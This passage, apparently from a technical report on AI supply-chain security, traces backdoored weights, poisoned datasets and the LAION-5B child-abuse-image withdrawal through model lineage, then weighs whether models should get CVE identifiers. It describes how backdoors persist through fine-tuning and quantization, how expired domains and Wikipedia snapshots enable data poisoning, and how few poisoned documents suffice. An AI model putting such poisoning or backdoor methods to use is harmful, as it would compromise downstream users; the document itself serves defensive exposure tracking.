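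A backdoor in the weights is different, because the child model starts with those weights. Further training can weaken the backdoor without removing it. In one experiment in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. That model scored 91.55% on the new task and one made from a clean base scored 91.68%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have told them apart.

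Other backdoors are more durable. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes some that stayed highly active after fine-tuning on other data, and others designed to appear only after a user fine-tunes the model, so testing the base model wouldn't reveal them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem. Backdoors that the researchers planted during a model's initial training rarely worked at that stage, because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format in which people would use it. Testing a base model is therefore not enough to clear the models made from it.

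Whether a backdoor survives a merge depends largely on which model it came from. If only `chat-7b` has it, a merge that gives `chat-7b` a weight of 0.3 keeps about 30% of the changes from `chat-7b`'s training, which may or may not be enough for the backdoor to work. If the backdoor is in `base-7b` and both parents of the merge are fine-tunes of `base-7b`, both may have it, and averaging them does little to dilute it.

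Quantization aims to preserve a model's behaviour, but a quantized copy can behave very differently from its original, as Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Quantization rounds each weight, so many slightly different full-precision models become the same quantized one. An attacker can use that freedom to publish a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once somebody quantizes it. A cosine of 0.998 between a copy and its original suggests that most backdoors would survive quantization, but testing only the original could still miss this kind of attack.

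Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this on three models and nine types of GGUF quantization. The measured effect was 88.7% for making the model write insecure code, 85.0% for inserting chosen content into answers, and 30.1% for making it refuse harmless requests. The attack can work even when the person who makes the quantized copy is honest and the copy's card correctly lists the parent. An analyst who cleared the quantized copies because they found nothing wrong with the parent would be wrong about all of them.

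A lineage match is therefore a reason to test the deployed model, but it doesn't prove that the model is bad. Brackwell's analyst finds deployment A with one query, because its record lists `base-7b` as an ancestor. Deployment B's record gives only the name `letters-7b`, so the analyst looks up the parent in the model card. For deployment C, Brackwell can ask the provider or try one of the methods that need only text replies.

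The test should use the model exactly as deployed, with the same precision, adapter and chat template. If the researcher has published the trigger, Brackwell can try it repeatedly. A backdoor that works 40% of the time would go undetected in ten independent tries with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the trigger is secret, or if fine-tuning may have changed what sets the backdoor off, a clean result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Replacing `letters-7b` with a model from another family may then take less work than trying to prove that it is safe.

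## LAION-5B: from a withdrawn dataset to the models trained on it

A fault in a model can also come from its training data, in which case the search starts from a dataset. LAION-5B is the best-documented case of a large dataset being withdrawn. It is a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. The non-profit LAION assembled it in 2022 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

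*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported on 20 December that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had sent suspect links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognizes known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches, so the researchers never viewed the images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

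LAION withdrew LAION-5B and the older LAION-400M on 19 December, after learning of the report from a journalist. It urged everyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspect links. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Thiel and two child-protection organizations.

LAION (2024) calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to known abuse material. That seems too strong, because LAION matched exact hashes, which miss resized images. In an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel also guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead. LAION is right that a dead link leads nowhere today, but a developer who followed it in 2022 may have received the image and trained on it.

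### How far the comparison with poisoning goes

LAION's software collected links to the unlawful images along with billions of others, and its filters missed them. No attacker had poisoned the dataset or planted a trigger phrase. The main concerns were the harm to the children in the images and the law against possessing such images.

An exposure search is still much the same in both cases. A few thousand bad entries are hidden among billions, and deleting the dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. Most people who run those models never had the data.

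Unlike in most malware disclosures, nobody could safely publish the bad entries. Thiel pointed out that copies of the dataset were in Git repositories, where a change log would show which links had been removed, and so where to find the images. LAION avoided this by removing tens of millions of other entries at the same time. People with an old copy can compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete whatever is missing from the new version, without learning which entries were illegal.

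### What happened to the models

The most widely used model trained on this data was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway released. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* gives its training history:

| Checkpoint | Started from | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| v1-1 | – | `laion2B-en`, then `laion-high-resolution` |
| v1-2 | v1-1 | `laion-improved-aesthetics` |
| v1-5 | v1-2 | `laion-aesthetics v2 5+` |

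None of these four datasets is named "LAION-5B", so a search for that name would miss an AIBOM for version 1.5 that listed only its last round of training. An analyst would need the two earlier checkpoints listed as ancestors and a record that all four datasets are subsets of LAION-5B.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after Thiel's report. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed the model the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset and called the removal a "planned deprecation". IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) suggests that its writers' questions to Hugging Face about the model prompted the removal. The model had more than 6 million downloads in the month before it was removed, though Hugging Face's figures count requests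 rather than people.

The removal left most copies in place. The model was still on Civitai, another model-sharing site, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai told the magazine that it didn't know what data the model had used, although the model card listed the data. The card quoted above comes from a copy that another account put on Hugging Face. Some users learned of the removal only because something stopped working. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai advised others to switch to a different repository.

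Companies gave differing accounts of their exposure. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, told 404 Media that its own models used a filtered subset of LAION-5B. Google said that it had used LAION data only in its first Imagen research model, that the data was LAION-400M, and that it had never released the model.

### A search from LAION-5B to hospital research

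*Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues, 2024) found that PLIP, a model that matches pathology images with text, had used some LAION-5B images, and that four other published medical models used PLIP. The researchers had to read papers and model cards to trace these links, which took at least two hours for each downstream model and more than 60 hours in total. With machine-readable lineage, the search would have taken a few seconds.

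But the result of that query would need interpreting. PLIP's developers used only about 32,000 images from LAION-5B. If they had picked them at random, the expected number of Thiel's suspected images among them would be

32,000 × 3,226 / 5,850,000,000 ≈ 0.018,

or a chance of about 2% that there was even one. At five times as many bad images, it would still be under 10%. The developers wanted pathology images, so the real chance is probably lower. IEEE Spectrum's statement that every model trained on LAION-5B had trained on abuse images therefore goes too far. It is very likely true of a model that used most of the dataset, and probably false of PLIP.

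### Why the dataset's name is a weak identifier

LAION distributed links and captions. Anyone who wanted to train a model had to download the images from the original websites, so two developers who used the same list on different dates got different data.

Some of the images become unavailable over time. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found about 10% of the links dead. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, lost about 30% of the image-text pairs when they downloaded an English subset of the cleaned version. They called the remaining 1.4 billion pairs Re-LAION-1.4B. Another team that downloads the same subset next year will probably get fewer images and may well use the same name.

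Other images change after a dataset is released. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared LAION-400M as first released in November 2021 with two later downloads. Of about 408 million images, 175 million had changed by April 2022 and 183 million by August. Many such changes are harmless, as when a website resizes its pictures.

Subsets add more names to track. Carlini and colleagues noticed that people rarely download the billion-image datasets in full and mostly use them as a source for smaller ones. Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version, has subsets too, such as the 19 million images in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Its name is also ambiguous because it comes in two versions, "research" and "research-safe".

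Datasets can also overlap when neither was derived from the other. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the CommonPool dataset shares a substantial part of its content with LAION-5B because both came from Common Crawl. A lineage search from LAION-5B would miss CommonPool, so finding the overlap would require comparing individual links or image hashes.

LAION had such hashes because Carlini and colleagues, in their work on poisoning, had advised it to publish a hash of every image so that downloaders could reject any that had changed. LAION computed the hashes in early 2023. A year later it looked for abuse images by comparing them with about 16 million hashes from the child-protection organizations, so nobody had to open a link. This is probably the best argument for recording item hashes before their uses are known.

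### Poisoning through expired domains

Carlini and colleagues described an attack that relies on expired domain names. Anyone who buys such a domain can serve new images at the old addresses, and everyone who later downloads the dataset receives them under the original captions. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, for $60. In a test, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases.

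The researchers bought a few lapsed domains and counted visitors without serving any images. Across the ten datasets they studied, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none, so the weakness has been demonstrated, but no attack using it is known.

Wikipedia has a related weakness that is easier to trace. It publishes dated snapshots, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before a snapshot is taken, and the edit will remain in that snapshot even if an editor reverses it minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia did nothing to stop them. But everyone who uses the same snapshot has the same text, so the snapshot's date is enough to tell who has the bad edit, whereas each developer's download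 of LAION is different.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much bad data it takes to change a model's behavior. They trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

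An analyst therefore can't dismiss a report because the poisoned share of a dataset is tiny. The number of poisoned documents is more informative, and it depends on which part of the dataset the developer used. If an attacker planted 250 documents and a developer trained on a random 30% of the dataset, the model would have seen about 75, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments. This is only a rough guide, since other attacks may need fewer documents and the attacker may have planted more than 250. The experiments also don't cover models above 13 billion parameters, though the trend up to that size gives no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

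### What a dataset record needs

In Brackwell's record for deployment A, the entry for the training data has only a name, `example-lab/public-letters`. Suppose that this dataset, like LAION-5B, is a list of links, in this case to web pages with letters on them. A useful entry would separate the list from what `example-lab` actually downloaded:

```json
{
  "type": "data",
  "bom-ref": "letters-data",
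  "name": "public-letters-english-download",
  "version": "2025-09-11",
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256",
    "content": "5d0e83b147fa29c6e18b60349ac7d5f2063e7b98d14fa2c578b09e36f5c1da47" } ],
  "pedigree": { "ancestors": [ {
    "type": "data",
    "name": "example-lab/public-letters",
    "version": "a61f0c93d27b48e51390fa6c84de275bc0319f6e"
  } ] },
  "properties": [
    { "name": "example-lab:filter", "value": "English, over 200 words" },
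    { "name": "example-lab:downloaded", "value": "2025-09-03 to 2025-09-11" },
    { "name": "example-lab:pages-received", "value": "1412870 of 1968004" },
    { "name": "example-lab:page-hashes", "value": "page-hashes.txt" }
  ]
}
```

The ancestor is the list of links, pinned to a specific commit. The main entry describes one download of the linked pages, with the dates and the filter used. The last property points to a file containing the SHA-256 hash of every page, and the hash near the top is the hash of that file. A single hash can show only whether two downloads are identical, which they almost never are. With the full file, an analyst can check whether a download included a particular bad page.

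In SPDX, `trainedOn` should link the model to the download, and `descendantOf` should link the download to the list. A `trainedOn` link to an element named "LAION-5B" would be valid, but the analyst would still face all the problems above.

Hashes for all of LAION-5B would take about 190 gigabytes at 32 bytes each, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images, so storage isn't a serious obstacle. The greater difficulty is that only the developer can record the hashes, and only at the time of the download. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a standard record for AI vulnerabilities that covers training data, but its worked example gives the dataset's source without a version or hash. The omission does little harm there because the dataset is MNIST, a fixed collection of handwritten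 digits. It would do more harm for a list of links like LAION-5B, because the images behind the links can change or disappear.

### Brackwell's three deployments

Suppose a researcher reports in May 2026 that a stranger bought a lapsed domain on 1 July 2025 and served 300 poisoned letters from it until October. Links to the letters are in `public-letters`. The researcher publishes the domain, the dates and the hash of each letter.

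A search for the dataset's name returns deployment A. Brackwell's original record doesn't show when `example-lab` downloaded the pages, so the analyst has to ask. The date Brackwell downloaded the model is irrelevant. If `example-lab` downloaded the pages in June 2025, the model did not get the letters from this dataset. With the fuller record, the analyst sees that the download was in September and looks up the 300 hashes in `page-hashes.txt`. If none are there, the links were dead that week or the filter removed the letters. If 280 are there, the model was trained on those 280 pages.

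The remaining model, `base-7b`, has no record of its training data. It could have been trained on the poisoned pages through an ordinary web crawl, under a dataset name unrelated to letters.

Deployment B's record lists no dataset, so the search by name misses it. An analyst who knows that B runs `letters-7b` can identify the dataset from the model card. But `example-lab` may have retrained the model on a new download of the dataset between B's restarts, so the analyst needs to get the model commits from B's start-up logs and then find out which download each commit was trained on.

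For deployment C, Brackwell has to ask the provider. It is better to send the domain, dates and hashes of the pages and ask whether any model sold under that model name since July 2025 was trained on them. If Brackwell asks only whether the provider uses `public-letters`, a provider that crawled the same pages itself could truthfully say no.

### When the maker doesn't disclose its data

Many developers won't say whether they trained their models on LAION. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have become cautious about disclosing training data, so it is hard to tell how far current image generators rely on LAION. Some give a partial answer. OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it didn't use LAION, but that doesn't rule out its having used the same images from another crawl.

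Testing a model is a poor substitute for a record of its training data. A membership inference test uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular item was in that data. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* could not confirm that every image in its set of known members had been in Stable Diffusion's training data, because the content behind the links may have changed. In a similar test, Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, compared a language model trained on legal documents with its base model and found no difference that would tie the answers to the dataset.

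Brackwell should therefore record "not disclosed" in the dataset field, with the date it asked, because a blank field could also mean that nobody checked. An analyst can then list every deployment with unknown data and decide which ones matter most. Treating those models as safer than the ones with a match would be a mistake. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was public, and he suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees.

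### Retrain, replace, test or accept

Retraining without the bad data is the only complete remedy, and few organizations that only use a model can do it. Stable Diffusion 1's developers reported that training took 150,000 GPU hours, or more than three weeks on the 256 processors they used. Many of the original images are no longer available, so the new training data would be missing more than the removed entries.

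Retraining even a small model can hurt its performance in unexpected ways. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes three open models whose developers retracted some of their training examples. They retrained only the two-billion-parameter model. Its score on a financial-sentiment test fell from 71.7% to 48.7%, while its score on a set of hard problems rose by 11.7 points. The other two models still reflect the retracted examples. An inventory should list the retrained model as a new version with its own dataset record, or the next search for models trained on the retracted examples will flag it by mistake.

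Some developers continue training the model on clean data instead, which takes less compute than starting again. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, this weakened a backdoor slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had inserted it. The analyst should still record the model as exposed.

For a company like Brackwell, replacing the model is usually the practical choice. Image models trained on the cleaned data are now available, and Nezhurina and colleagues found that models trained on Re-LAION-1.4B followed the same performance trends as earlier ones trained on LAION's original English subset. A company may also be legally required to delete a model. By December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission had used "algorithm disgorgement", an order to delete models built on improperly obtained data, in five cases.

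Testing can reveal a backdoor with a known trigger, but it doesn't help with the problem in LAION-5B, and trying to make a model produce child sexual abuse images could itself be a crime. Anyone who still has images downloaded through the original list also has a legal problem, whatever happens to the models. Staff shouldn't open the files to check them. The company should take legal advice, then either delete the collection or clean it by comparing it with Re-LAION-5B.

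Acceptance is often reasonable. PLIP doesn't generate images, and the chance that it trained on any of the suspected images Thiel identified is small. Nearly everyone already accepts ordinary errors in training data. Gracia found about 12,200 retracted scientific papers in peS2o, a public training dataset, and 79% of them had no mention of the retraction. A dataset of EU law still contained 1,989 of 2,082 errors that had been officially corrected. Nobody is going to retrain a model for each of these. If deployment C answers customers' questions about insurance law, Brackwell would do better to give the model the current text of the law with each question and have someone check a sample of its answers.

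## Whether models should get CVE identifiers

In the cases so far, somebody at Brackwell had to read an advisory and search for the names or hashes it listed. A scanner does this work for ordinary libraries. Every night it downloads new vulnerability records, checks their package names and versions against the company's SBOMs, and opens a ticket for each match.

The scanner relies on two identifiers. One, such as a CVE number, identifies the flaw, so people can tell when an advisory, a scan result and a supplier's e-mail concern the same problem. The other, such as a package URL, identifies the affected item and is used to find it in the inventory. Models on Hugging Face already have package URLs, but most lack a public record linking their URL to a flaw, and people disagree about whether the CVE Program should provide one.

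### Records for flaws and records for malware

The CVE Program relies on CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), mainly software companies, security firms and national response teams, to assign most CVE identifiers. Each CNA assigns identifiers within an agreed scope and publishes a record for each one.

GitHub issues its own identifiers, which begin with GHSA, and often links them to CVE numbers. Its staff review advisories only for packages in certain registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript.

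OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) is both a record format that began at Google and a public database of records in that format from GitHub and many other sources. An OSV record gives a package's registry and its exact name there, so a program can match it with less guesswork than a CVE record that gives only a company and a product name.

A malicious package needs a different kind of record, because it has no fixed version to upgrade to and the only advice is to remove it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, collects such records in OSV format, with identifiers that begin with MAL. Some security companies also assign private identifiers. *Risks in AI Models*, from the security company Mend, describes a WS series for flaws that may not have a CVE number yet and an MSC series for malicious packages. Mend's customers can act on an MSC number at once, but other companies'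 scanners won't recognize it.

| Identifier | Usual subject | Can the affected item be a Hugging Face model or dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw in a product | Yes in principle, at a CNA's discretion |
| GHSA | A flaw or malware in a registry package | Not as a reviewed entry, unless GitHub adds the registry |
| OSV | A flaw in an open-source package | Only as a Git repository with a range of commits |
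| MAL | A package that is malicious as a whole | Same as OSV |

In 2025, neither GitHub's nor OSV's list of registries included Hugging Face. Both lists grow, so a team should check them before relying on this. Every Hugging Face model and dataset is a Git repository, so someone could use OSV's Git option to write a valid record for a bad model. However, most scanners look packages up by registry and name and would probably ignore the record.

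### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

The fullest argument against is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. NVIDIA sorts the CVEs that people propose for models into three categories:

1. Flaws in the application or framework around the model, such as careless handling of user sessions. These should get CVEs, but for the software.
2. Supply chain problems, such as tampered weights, poisoned datasets and compromised repositories. NVIDIA would leave these to supply chain security.
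3. Statistical behaviour, such as memorizing training data or misreading an image that someone has subtly altered. NVIDIA doesn't count these as vulnerabilities and expects application designers to allow for them.

NVIDIA compares a model to a database. In a blind SQL injection attack, an attacker sends crafted queries through a badly written application and extracts secrets one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed on the queries. In the same way, a model that answers a hostile prompt is doing ordinary inference, and the application should have limited who could query the model or checked its output.

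For any proposed CVE, NVIDIA asks whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no, because any model that people can query freely is open to the same families of attack.

The exception is deliberate poisoning, where an attacker plants a backdoor during training. The resulting weights are a particular file that people can track, and NVIDIA accepts that a CVE may be useful. Even then, it often prefers checks on where the data and weights came from.

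This argument is convincing for statistical behaviour. In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, published note VU#425163, warning that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, give wrong answers. A search for affected deployments would return nearly every model a company has, so the number is useless for deciding which one to take offline.

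The argument is weaker for supply chain problems. Checks on origin and authenticity can stop a bad download, but if a model is found to be malicious after a company has downloaded it, somebody has to publish a record that names the model so the company can find out. NVIDIA doesn't propose such a record for the cases it excludes from CVE.

Malicious code that runs while a model loads may get no CVE under NVIDIA's categories. NVIDIA would assign any CVE to the loading framework, reasoning that a safer file format removes the risk. But the framework may have no flaw. The fake `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` model from November ran its Python modules only where someone had set `trust_remote_code=True`, and a documented setting that works as documented is not normally a vulnerability. In that case, neither the library nor the model would get a CVE. A safer format also would not help a server that has already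 loaded the malicious file.

### The case for

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues at CERT/CC used a thought experiment to explore what would change if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, first for the algorithms and then for individual trained models.

The paper's main reason for giving models CVE numbers is that security teams in effect manage CVE numbers, not vulnerabilities. Their scanners identify which version of a program a server runs and look up its CVE numbers. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) required a CVE number for every entry, and when federal rules required agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually took "known" to mean listed in the NVD. A flaw without a CVE number could therefore be well known to researchers but not to the people who patch servers. The paper found no clear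 line of communication between these two groups and suggested that CVE numbers might create one.

Spring and colleagues also had a precedent for giving CVE numbers to flaws that aren't bugs in one program. CVE-2004-2761 covers a weakness in MD5, a hash algorithm, so it applies to every product that relies on MD5 for security. The CVE rules allow one number for a shared design if nobody can use the design securely. But one number for a whole family of models would have the same drawback as CERT/CC's note on classifiers. The case for numbering individual models is stronger, because a record for one model can point to one repository.

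Spring and Christine Lai later made a similar argument in a 2023 post for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, calling for CVE-like identifiers for AI models. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* called this a "pretty bad recommendation" because CVEs already create a lot of noise and AI systems don't behave the same way every time. The first objection has grown stronger. Sivesind (2026) reported in *The NVD Course Correction* that by April 2026, record numbers of CVEs had led the US standards agency NIST to change how it runs the NVD. The second objection applies to a prompt that works one time in five, but not to a repository with an infostealer in it or a file whose hash anyone can check.

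Others accept that CVE fits models badly and propose something new. Fazelnia and colleagues argue that CVE and the NVD suit static flaws in code and can't represent faults that come from training data or model behaviour. They call for a global database of AI vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* identifies the same problem but proposes connecting the new work to the existing system for sharing vulnerability information.

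The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance already runs a separate database, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which accepts contributions and gives each vulnerability its own identifier. In March, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. It also noted that AVID focuses on the development phase and doesn't yet cover deployment. AVID's taxonomy may help an auditor describe a risk, but it can't supply the records of newly identified bad models that a nightly scanner needs, because it has no visible entries after 2023.

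*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes identifiers for safety hazards, separate from those for security flaws. The companies that build the AI systems would issue them, since no central body exists to do so. The paper acknowledges that this could lead to overlapping numbers and misinformation about which components a hazard affects. A malicious model would also have no identifier, since the attacker who built it would be responsible for issuing one.

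Any identifier scheme would be hard to apply to hosted models. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a system for reporting AI flaws in machine-readable form, points out that most consumer models are behind closed APIs. Users can't see the version, and a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once the provider has changed something. Some flaws also affect models from several providers. For deployment C, Brackwell couldn't tell whether its provider's current version has a flaw, even with a perfect record of that flaw.

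### An early CVE for a learned model

CVE-2019-20634 already covers a learned model, the classifier in a commercial e-mail filter called Proofpoint Email Protection. The filter wrote the classifier's scores into the headers of the messages it processed. Will Pearce and Nick Landers used those scores to train a copy of the classifier. They could study the copy to learn which features earned a good score, and an attacker could use that knowledge to write malicious messages that the real filter would let through.

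Advocates can point out that the flaw got an ordinary CVE number even though the attacker's target was what the model had learned. But the case fits NVIDIA's reasoning just as well. NVIDIA traces nearly all such copying to unrestricted queries or overly detailed outputs, and this product's headers exposed scores that recipients didn't need. A supplier could remove those scores without retraining anything.

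The record works for an exposure search because it names a product that companies buy, Proofpoint Email Protection. It describes the affected releases as "through 2019-09-08", with a date instead of the version number that most records use. A company could tell from its list of suppliers that it was exposed, without knowing anything about the model inside the product.

### The CVE Program's own position

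The CVE Program took some time to reach a view. In early January 2025, its AI Working Group was still trying to clarify when AI-related flaws should get identifiers, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The group also surveyed opinion on which AI cases deserve a CVE number. Later that month, the CVE Program (2025) described the results as "surprisingly mixed", and the group was still defining basic terms such as "model" and "system".

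On 18 February 2025 the CVE Program published a post titled "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities". The next day, the CVE Program (2025) noted that the group was seeking comments from CNAs and other AI groups, so the post opened a consultation more than it settled the matter. By October the group had a draft playbook for companies that release products with AI in them. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that month, the group emphasized that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's view, but it allows that some problems may arise in the models.

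The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August, forbid a CNA to decide for or against assigning a CVE identifier solely because the technology is AI. Refusing to assign identifiers to any flaws in models would therefore seem to break the rules, as would assigning them to everything that involves a model. The flaw still has to be a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a CNA can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign the identifier.

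Two provisions on malicious code in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) matter most for the repositories of 2026, and both predate the recent argument about models. CNAs must not treat "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability. But they may treat a malicious modification to a product, such as a backdoor, as one. For example, CVE-2024-3094 covers a backdoor that an attacker put into the compression tool xz.

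No CNA has published a ruling on the cases below, but a plausible reading of the rules is this:

| Case | Likely result |
|---|---|
| An attacker's own repository, such as `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` | No CVE, because it is malware from the start |
| A genuine model whose chat template an attacker has changed | A CNA may assign one |
| A genuine model with a backdoor from poisoned training data | A CNA may assign one |
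| A model with a backdoor that researchers published as a demonstration | No CVE, because the rules exclude flaws made for research or teaching |
| LAION-5B and its links to abuse images | Probably no CVE, because the harm isn't a breach of a product's security |

The first row is debatable. The fake Privacy Filter copied OpenAI's description, and perhaps its weights, so someone could call it a modified version of OpenAI's product. But OpenAI's repository never changed, and a CVE that named OpenAI's model would send people to the wrong model. HiddenLayer, itself a CNA, published its advisory without a CVE number.

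The rules are also written for products whose suppliers want to fix them. A CNA that isn't the supplier should make a good-faith effort to notify the supplier before assigning a number, which for Mir2k's models would mean trying to notify the attacker.

A CVE record for a model might also omit the models derived from it. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code share one CVE number, and the record needs to name only one of them. If a CNA applied this rule to weights and assigned a number to a backdoor in `base-7b`, the record could omit all 22 of the model's descendants and still be complete under the rules. Brackwell would still need lineage data to connect the number to `letters-7b`.

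### Who assigns numbers in practice

OpenAI became a CVE Numbering Authority and explained in a November 2025 policy which flaws would get CVE identifiers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content, which OpenAI handles through other channels. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but usually not to flaws on its own servers.

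A customer who uses OpenAI's models through the API, as in deployment C, should therefore not expect a CVE when something goes wrong on the provider's side. The CVE Program allows CVEs for hosted services and has a tag for products that exist only in that form. OpenAI's choice not to issue them makes sense if a CVE is an instruction to update something, because the customer has nothing to update. It is less helpful to a customer who wants to know whether its data passed through a faulty system last month. OpenAI also distributes open weights, such as the real Privacy Filter, and its policy leaves open whether these count as software.

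*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used language models to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and count those that concern AI. One model proposed a category for each record and another criticized the choice. The system put about 2,000 records (1.57%) in two AI categories. About 1,340 were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, and about 670 involved attacks on AI itself, such as those in NIST's list of adversarial techniques. Attacks on AI itself became more common in the records from 2024.

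So the CVE list already contains hundreds of entries about attacks on AI, but this doesn't mean hundreds of models have CVEs. A prompt injection flaw in an e-mail assistant counts as an attack on AI, although the affected product is the assistant. The sorting is also uncertain because CVE descriptions are short, and Maugeri recommends adding the full advisories in future work. The two-to-one split fits the experience of the people who maintain the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of mistake behind vulnerabilities. CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, from April 2026, lists only four such weaknesses and notes that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from mistakes common to most software.

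However, CWE differs from NVIDIA on one point. It classifies weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from code, configuration or data. Under that approach, a fault is not excluded just because it is in the weights.

A researcher needs somewhere to report a flaw before anybody can assign it a CVE identifier. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists by the research company Gartner. They searched bug bounty platforms, security contact files and the vendors' own websites, and collected 168 policy documents. They coded every passage about AI in the 48 policies that had any. Two of them separately coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

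Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no public way to report a flaw. Among makers of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had none, compared with 8% of model providers. The 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws made up 18% of the sample. The policies treated different flaws very differently:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
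| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The most common reasons vendors gave for excluding a flaw were that it had no demonstrable security impact or was expected behaviour. Some said they couldn't reproduce such flaws reliably, and two said they couldn't patch them. NVIDIA gives much the same reasons for keeping statistical behaviour out of CVE. Poisoned data and compromised supply chains, the flaws that matter most for an AI inventory, are among those that vendors usually accept when their policies mention them. But only seven policies mention data poisoning and five mention the supply chain, so a larger sample could easily change those acceptance rates.

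A vendor that accepts a report may also never publish it. It can pay the researcher, replace the weights and tell nobody, which leaves its customers with nothing to search for. Gartner's lists contain companies with products to sell, but anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face. Piao and colleagues count Hugging Face among nine vendors that actively support AI reports, so reporting to Hugging Face is probably the best option when the owner of a model there has no policy for handling reports.

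### How a CVE record would name a model

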